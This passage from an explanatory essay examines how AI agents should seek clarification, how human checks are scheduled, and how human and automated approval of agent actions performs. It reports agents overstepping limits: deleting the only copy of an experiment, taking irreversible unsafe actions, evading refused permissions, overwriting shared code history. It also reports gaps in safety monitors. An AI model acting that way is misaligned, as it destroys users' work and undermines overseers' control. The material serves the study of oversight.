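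A model's stated confidence can also mix up two kinds of doubt. A coding agent may be certain that its deletion command will work but unsure whether the developer wants the folder gone. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model report two numbers, one for how much the request leaves open and one for its confidence in the action. The instructions tell it to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. This is a better question to ask the model, but the number is still the model's own estimate, and an agent that relies on it should check it against what users turn out to want.

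An agent can also err by looking only one question ahead. In the game where acting gains 2 points if two numbers differ and loses 1 if they match, an agent that learns only one number still can't tell whether they match. Learning both raises its average score from 0.5 to 1. If each question took away 0.1 points, asking both would be worthwhile, but an agent that values them one at a time would ask neither. Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both use one-step lookahead to keep the calculation manageable.

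Someone must then decide how much weight to give the demands on the person's attention. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, so the tenth counts no more than the first, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. REVOIR lets the user choose how many words she is willing to read and write per message. Messages within that allowance carry no penalty, and the penalty grows as they exceed it. But length is a crude measure of effort. "Will anyone need this folder?" is five words long, and answering it could take an hour of calls to the finance department.

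LookOut's users could set the payoffs themselves or choose the two probabilities at which it would ask and act. Choosing thresholds is easier, but each one still implies particular payoffs. In the appointment example, a user who wants LookOut to ask only when the probability is above 0.30 is treating an interruption as a loss of 3 points. If she keeps the same thresholds for actions with higher stakes, LookOut will ask about those actions too rarely.

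The exact cost of asking often doesn't affect whether the assistant should ask. When p is 2/3 in that example, it should ask at any cost below 6.7 points. But when p is 0.97, the answer is worth only 0.6 points, so the assistant should ask if the cost is 0.5 but not if it is 1. Most of an office agent's steps are probably like the second case, so a small change in the cost could add or remove a large share of its questions.

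Whoever decides how much an interruption counts may not bear the loss when an agent doesn't ask. According to Wang and colleagues, when staff are busy, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass a case to a person. That makes sense if staff time is scarcer, but a customer whose problem never reaches a person may bear the loss. A developer using her own agent bears both the interruption and most of the damage, so she is the natural person to decide how much an interruption counts. Her employer has reason to decide how heavily to count losses from actions like deleting financial records, where the damage goes well beyond her.

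## How often should a long task stop for checking?

The rules for asking cover one decision at a time, but the steps in a long task build on each other. Suppose the coding agent moves the company's financial records to a new server in 20 steps, and at step 12 it reads 3 April as 4 March. Every report it builds after that has the wrong dates. If the developer checks only at the end, she has to go through 12 steps to find the mistake, and the agent has to redo nine. If she had checked after steps 10 and 14, she would have gone through two steps to find it, and the agent would have redone three. But each check takes her time, even when nothing is wrong.

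Long chains of steps also fail more often. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a 20-step task is completed without an error only 36% of the time. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this calculation to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can allow a much longer task, although it also finds that models' accuracy doesn't stay constant over a long run.

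### How errors spread

Agents' mistakes tend to cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In programming, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

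After making a mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Programming agents usually overlooked their own mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but without such tests to guide a repair, they succeeded only 19% of the time.

A mistake can stay hidden for most of a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before the failure showed was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the failure showed, but the agents seldom acted on it.

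Looking only at the latest step is a poor check. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own.

### The cycle of checking and repair

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where in a task the checks should go. They first watched eight people each supervise commercial agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

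Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either, and one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." When a result was wrong, they usually went through the same cycle:

- **Confirm:** compare the result on the screen with what they had asked for.
- **Diagnose:** go back to the beginning and inspect each step until they find the first wrong one.
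- **Correct:** tell the agent what it should have done.
- **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Some people did not follow this pattern. An experienced Overcooked player skipped straight to the part of the game where the error had to be. Others fixed a small mistake in the finished file themselves. In some cases it was unclear whether there was an error, such as when the agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links.

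### Calculating the schedule

In the model, each step m has a probability p(m) of being right, provided that every earlier step was right. Once a step goes wrong, all later work counts as wrong until the person corrects the error. This is harsher than what Rahman and colleagues observed, especially in programming, where agents often recovered by themselves.

Suppose the person has verified the work up to step i. Let V(i) be the expected time that checking and repair will still take if she schedules the remaining checks as well as possible. If her next check comes after step j, the expected time is

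T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)].

The symbol Σ means adding up the expression for every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm the result, D the time to inspect one step, F the time to explain the correction and R the time to redo one step. (The paper lets these times differ between steps.)

If there is no error, the person confirms the result and continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, she inspects the m − i steps up to and including step m and explains the correction. The agent then redoes steps m to j. The redone steps could also fail, so she now knows only that the work is right up to step m − 1, and the remaining time is V(m − 1).

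The probabilities come from multiplying the steps' success and failure rates. If the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time, the chance that the first error is at step 2 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible positions of the next check. Finding it requires the values for later steps, so the calculation starts at the end, where there is always a final check, and works backwards. For a 16-step task, this means evaluating 136 pairs of a starting point and a next check instead of comparing all 32,768 possible schedules.

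### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take 1 unit of time. The example leaves out F. The person has to explain each correction no matter when she finds the error, so F doesn't affect where the checks go.

Nothing remains after the final check, so V(5) = 0. From step 4, the only possible next check is after step 5:

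V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × [1 + 1 + V(4)], which gives V(4) ≈ 1.53.

From step 3, checking after both step 4 and step 5 takes 3.06 units on average, while checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so the person should wait until step 5. Working backwards in the same way gives the best next check from every earlier step.

Zhou and colleagues report a schedule in which the person, once she has verified step 1, checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5. Solving the formula exactly gives checks only after steps 2 and 5. The expected times below exclude the agent's first run through the five steps, which takes the same time under every schedule.

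| Checks after | Expected time for checking and repair |
|---|---|
| Step 5 only | 9.7 |
| Every step | 9.0 |
| Steps 2, 3 and 5 | 8.0 |
| Steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 |

Both schedules put more checks near the start because the unreliable steps are there. The chance that something goes wrong is 51% over steps 1 and 2 but only 35% over steps 3 to 5, so she can leave those last three steps until the end to check. If the same five success rates came in reverse order, the best times to check would be after steps 3 and 5, closer together at the end.

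In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the unreliable steps came in the middle of a 16-step task, and the checks clustered there. If every step were equally reliable and took equally long to check and redo, the checks would be roughly evenly spaced.

In practice, early steps should often be treated as less reliable, because the agent may have misunderstood what the user wants and neither of them has much evidence yet about how well it will do. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with cautious estimates of the success rates and raising them as the user corrects early errors, which spreads out the later checks. Later checks should also be further apart if each takes longer, as it might when there is more finished work to review.

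### The user study

In the main study, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with only a final check. The model used an assumed accuracy per step of 87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for Overcooked.

The scheduled checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% in shopping, 7% in image editing and 16% in Overcooked. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks, 7 preferred a single final check and 2 had no preference. Most didn't feel the checks disrupted their work.

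The time saved depended heavily on where in the task the agent went wrong. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Participants spent more time on confirmations in total, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because there was less work to review.

The 13.54% figure is probably too high for the model's assumed error rates, because the study deliberately inserted an agent mistake into both trials of every comparison. At the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would have contained no mistake, and intermediate checks could only have slowed those runs down.

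The study also counted waiting as the user's time. The agent's execution took up 78% of the average trial, and participants had nothing else to do while it ran. A user who did other work during the wait would save less from a shorter wait and lose more from each interruption. The schedule also assumes that the user spots any error at every check, however many checks she has already made that day.

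Participants never tried another schedule of intermediate checks, such as one every four steps, so their preference shows only that they liked having some. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with randomly placed checks in a simulation with 5,000 runs per schedule. Too few checks led to a lot of repeated work, while too many led to time wasted on confirmation. Their schedule was only slightly faster than random checks at the best frequency. For tasks made up of similar steps, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position.

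### What happens as agents become more reliable?

Zhou and colleagues' figure that agents complete only about 30% of multi-step tasks is out of date. Agents tested by Rahman and colleagues solved 75.6% of the tasks on one programming benchmark and 81.8% on a benchmark of computer terminal tasks at the first attempt. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step task, the model places checks after nearly every step when steps succeed 70% of the time or less, but keeps only the final check when they succeed 99% of the time.

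Longer tasks would still need intermediate checks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a formula for a simpler case, in which every step is equally reliable and the agent redoes everything since the last check if it contains an error. If a check costs as much as c steps and each step fails with probability ε, the best interval is

½ × [√(c² + 4c/β) − c], where β = −ln(1 − ε).

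When errors are rare, this is close to √(c/ε). If a check costs as much as four steps, the formula gives these intervals:

| Chance that a step is right | Best number of steps between checks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4 or 5 |
| 97% | about 10 |
| 99% | about 18 |
| 99.9% | about 61 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes errors ten times rarer, but the interval between checks becomes only 3.4 times as long. If the developer responded by giving the agent tasks ten times as long, each task would need about three times as many checks as before.

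Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 16-step arithmetic problems. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the interval that required the least total work, among those they tried, was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. A program did the checking and never missed an error, which can't be expected of a person.

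Checking at regular intervals is less suitable when some stages of the work matter more than others. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an AI model checked a coding agent's steps. The agent solved 75.0% of its tasks with a check every five steps and slightly more, 76.6%, with checks only in the closing phase, which reduced the share of steps checked from 21% to 4%.

### Which answers lose their value with delay?

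Checks can catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but a clarifying question at the right time might prevent the misunderstanding. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They removed some information from the instructions for 84 tasks, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed. For comparison, they ran each task with full instructions and with the information never supplied. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that something was missing.

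The missing information could be the goal (such as the format of the result), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule the result must meet) or background context. The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

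| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

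On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal was very valuable at the start of a task but had lost most of its value 30% of the way through. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the agents assumed a different format. When they learned the right format halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, since an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find out by looking.

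The results don't support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, at least as a general rule. On SWE-Bench Pro, even answers at 90% were better than none. This may be partly because some of these tasks normally took a single action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment. Each row of the table also rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence. On the third benchmark, a simulated office, the agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and timing made no clear difference.

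In a separate test, the researchers let three models ask questions on the office tasks, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three and may ask at different rates, but the test shows that an agent that can ask won't always ask in time.

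Together with the 29% saving on early errors in Zhou and colleagues' study, this is a good reason to settle the goal before the agent starts. Claude Code users can do this in plan mode. In the server move, the developer could point out then that the company writes dates with the day before the month, so no later check would have to catch the error.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Zhou and colleagues' model measures a mistake by the time it takes to find it and redo the work. This doesn't account for permanent losses, such as the agent deleting the invoices beyond recovery at step 7. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the model would schedule the only check of a 16-step task after step 16, too late to prevent the deletion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

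Such a check has to come before the action, and it should cover the steps that led to the action as well as the command itself. A correctly written deletion command could still remove the wrong folder because of an earlier mistake. If the agent has taken 30 steps since the last check and each had a 99% chance of being right, there is a 26% chance that at least one was wrong.

Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions by agents and found them, including in runs that had counted as successes. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the run still counted as solved. Of the 65 unsafe actions they found, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent never acknowledged a risk.

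Restoring an earlier state of the agent would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined. They also warn that a restored agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect outside it, such as payments.

An agent can ask before every irreversible step without asking often. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five levels of reversibility, taking into account the details of each action. They built a guard that uses these levels to decide when to require approval, and tested it on recorded runs. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and could be traced to a particular action. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine requests for approval. But their experiments with files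 and databases showed that whether someone can undo an action depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since, so a fixed label can be wrong.

Small irreversible effects can also add up. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". The harder an action is to reverse, the more of the budget it uses, and the agent must stop for a person's approval when the budget runs out. An agent deleting many small files would eventually have to stop, even if no single deletion would justify a request.

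*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. How far to relax them depends on the possible loss. In the invoice example, the agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 4%. If a wrong deletion lost 10,000 points instead of 100, that threshold would fall to 0.04%. It would take thousands of similar deletions without an error to show that the agent is that reliable.

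A request for confirmation before an irreversible step doesn't have to hold up the whole task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the agent keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer. While the developer finds out whether the auditor needs the old invoices, the agent can keep compressing log files. It should look at the folder again before deleting it, in case something has changed.

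## Do people still judge well when they are asked often?

The schedules for checking a long task assume that the person notices any mistake the agent shows her. Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large test of that assumption. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

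The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue within a session can't explain why 83% of the commands got through near the start. The testers may already have had a habit of approving, or may not have recognised the danger from the text of a command. Either way, fewer prompts would solve only the smaller part of the problem.

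Human review also added little to automated review. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the reviewer missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Testers caught 5% of those 116 commands, which is below their average, so the commands that were hard for the reviewer seem to have been hard for people too.

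### How much does the tester study prove?

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The testers also had nothing at stake, and someone who believes she is in a disposable test environment may reasonably approve a command she would refuse on her company's server. But people who know they are being evaluated should be more careful than usual, and these testers still approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

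Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The reviewer probably did not get its score by blocking indiscriminately, because it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test. That test used a sample of 10,000 actions that Claude Code had attempted for Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026).

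The decline over a session is less certain than the overall gap. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

The company also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

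This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If these systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Still, the result is in the same direction as the experiment's, and it comes from people working on their own projects.

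### What do approval rates show?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them concerned harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The two rates also measure different things, since people often reject a plan to improve it, not because it is dangerous. Still, users who reject this many plans are probably reading them.

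A plan is also easier for the user to judge than a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). She sees the plan before much has happened, it is in ordinary language, and she can answer the questions it raises, such as whether anyone needs the old invoices. Judging a command mostly requires knowing the state of the system, which the agent has usually examined more closely than she has. Asking her to approve each command therefore tends to leave the decision to the less informed side.

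Many users avoid these prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules were as broad as the "python" rule that some Codex users inside OpenAI had set. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. So for many users, the realistic alternative to automated review is to let most actions run unchecked.

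Developers' own accounts are more flattering. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the researchers suspect the true share who have become less careful is higher.

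Most respondents tried to save their attention for the requests that seemed to need it. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it also requires time. One interviewee said that, with a three-hour deadline, they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

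The researchers conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference. If the developer has clicked "yes" to 30 deletions in a row, the agent shouldn't infer that she would be happy to stop being asked about them.

Failures of user review have also contributed to actual damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Such failures contributed to 105 of these incidents, some of which involved both of two causes. In 80, the user had let the agent run without approving each action, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the user was approving. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

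Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage or how often the damage is permanent. The reports do show that approval can fail because some users give up on prompts when there are too many, and because others answer them without the facts they need.

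### How can more requests make a team less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. Let ℓ be the number of requests she has already handled. The chance that she catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can review before her attention starts to slip. Each request after that lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, until the chance reaches a minimum, r_min, of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but her chance of catching one falls to 60% after 45 requests and to 20% after 65, where it stays.

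A needless request wastes time and, once she is past her capacity, also makes her 2 percentage points less likely to catch each dangerous action that follows, until her chance of catching one reaches its floor.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which ten are dangerous and evenly spread. If it asks about all 100, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 misses 4.8 of the dangerous ones on average. If it asks about only 40, including eight of the dangerous ones, two dangerous actions go ahead without review, but the reviewer is less tired and misses only 0.6 of the other eight. The average number of dangerous actions that go ahead falls from 4.8 to 2.6.

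The improvement depends on the agent choosing well. If it picked the 40 actions at random, it would ask about only four of the ten dangerous ones on average, and about 6.4 would get through, which is more than if it asked about everything.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases, a language model scored the rest, and the system asked about every action that scored above a threshold. The results below show the effect of varying that threshold, and count every action not labelled safe as dangerous.

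| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if it asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the reviewer's decline instead of measuring it in people. Turan points out that the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even after a break. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and the labels were one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

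Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the model overestimates reviewers. The testers' best catch rate, about 17% early in a session, was below the model's lowest, 20%. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in her first 50 requests and 5% after that. In the example with 100 actions, she would catch 1.1 of the ten dangerous ones if the agent asked about everything and 1.4 if it asked selectively. More than eight would get through either way, so a company with reviewers like these has to change more than the number of requests.

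### Rules that users write in advance

A user could avoid repeated requests by setting rules once, but in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people's own rules blocked less overreach than the alternatives. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

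One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model had flagged as needing a person. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Automated selection | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
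| Excess actions that participants approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excess actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer excess actions than people who approved each action. The 14.5-point gap from automated selection was less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

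Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules themselves seldom determined whether an action went ahead. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under the rules. All the private-data actions in the simulated day were excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule. Participants couldn't know when they set the rule that all these actions would be excessive, and keeping the choice open probably seemed cautious.

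The people who set rules for which requests came back to them received fewer requests than the people who were asked to approve every one, yet they approved more of the excess ones. This doesn't fit the simple account that people judge better when they are asked less. The experiment can't explain the difference, because the people who set rules saw only the requests those rules sent back, and the designs differed in several ways at once. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, but nobody tested this.

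In the second group, the model had picked out all seven excess actions, and participants then approved 46% of them. A system that finds the right actions but leaves every decision to the user can do no better than the user's judgement. Auto mode in Claude Code instead blocks an action itself and lets the agent look for another way.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Under their own rules, 31 people were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them agreed. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would be glad of it. There were also no real accounts or money at stake. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, although they blocked quite different numbers of excess actions, and this may be the result that matters most to designers.

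### Prompts that state consequences

If people approve dangerous actions because they don't understand them, a better prompt could help even if the number of requests stays the same. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this on actions that look harmless by themselves. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only these gives the user no reason to refuse.

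Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
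| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt quoted the user's instructions, highlighted the relevant earlier steps and included a sentence above the buttons stating that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. She still had to judge for herself whether this broke her instructions.

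Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the estimate is imprecise. The adjusted difference from the full log was a 7.9-point reduction, with a plausible range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Stating the consequence made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead the reviewer, so each claim should link to the recorded steps behind it.

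Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were bad. In real use, a person may see hundreds of good requests before a bad one, and will probably expect the next to be good too. This may be one reason why people stopped a much larger share of bad requests in this experiment, and in the simulated day of email and travel, than in Anthropic's study. In the simulated day, 7 of 18 actions were excessive, and people asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the excessive ones. With the short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused 45% of bad requests. Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks and prompts also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from bad requests being rarer.

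Better prompts also take longer to read. Fifty decisions at 33 seconds each would take nearly half an hour, twice as long as with the short prompt. Stating consequences therefore works best when the agent makes fewer requests, which also makes each request more informative if it picks the right ones.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts show whether and how the user can undo the action, and that they distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a folder might overwrite the files in it and count that as respecting the refusal. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it carried on without asking, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

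### Reviewing plans and finished work

People can also review larger pieces of work less often. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people pay real attention to plans, and correcting a misunderstanding takes the least work at that stage. But reviewing a plan can't catch problems that come up later, like the full disk that led one agent to delete weeks of computation.

A system can also hold back the agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end of the task. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this. The agent works on what looks like the real files, but the originals don't change until the user accepts the edits. After each command, the agent can see which files it altered and go back to an earlier state. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user about sensitive files when the agent tries to access them.

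Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the agent judged that the changes fit its goal, but they remained on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99% of the time) and interrupted the user less often.

This removes much of the pressure from each decision, because approving a command no longer makes its effects permanent. The user still has to spot the problem in the final review, and the experiment didn't measure whether real people would. Emails, payments and changes to remote databases lie outside the file system, so they need some other protection.

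In coding work, the final review covers only part of what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the code an agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it, and notes that researchers know little about whether developers who check one carefully also check the other. A developer could read every line of a finished change and never learn that the agent had deleted a shared folder to make room for the build.

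### What the automated reviewer misses

Automated review removes most approval requests without asking users to predict anything. Claude Code first allows file searches and other actions that can't change anything, as well as edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually reverse. Almost everything else goes to the reviewing model. In the version Anthropic described in March, a quick first check leaned towards blocking and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced that to 0.4%.

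The second check also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, the full system missed about nine (17%). The sample is small because such cases are hard to collect. Some were included because the employee had refused the action when asked, so careful people do catch some of these actions. The reviewer has since changed, and the 89% in the August study came from different commands.

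In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code). Claude then tried to overwrite the code's shared history, and the reviewer took the user's request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

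The reviewer also reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue it into approving something. As a result, it can't always tell where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a particular job that the user never named, the reviewer can't see whether Claude looked the job up or made it up.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes giving an automated reviewer better evidence by showing it a report of what a command did to the system, as well as the command's text. The system keeps the changes only if the reviewer allows them. Prompts that state consequences give human reviewers similar evidence.

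Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. The advice is reasonable, but it depends on the review being careful. The testers' average doesn't show how much an experienced engineer would catch in a single change to her own database if she had time to read it, but it does suggest that she wouldn't catch much if the change came after dozens of other prompts that afternoon.

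The evidence favours dividing the work between an automated reviewer and the user. The automated reviewer should handle ordinary commands, where human review adds almost nothing. The user should review the plan, where her knowledge of what she wants matters most, and the few actions that nobody can undo, with their consequences explained in plain language. For things she never wants, a standing "never" rule is more useful than an "ask" rule because it doesn't depend on how well she judges later.

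### Does removing prompts push people out?

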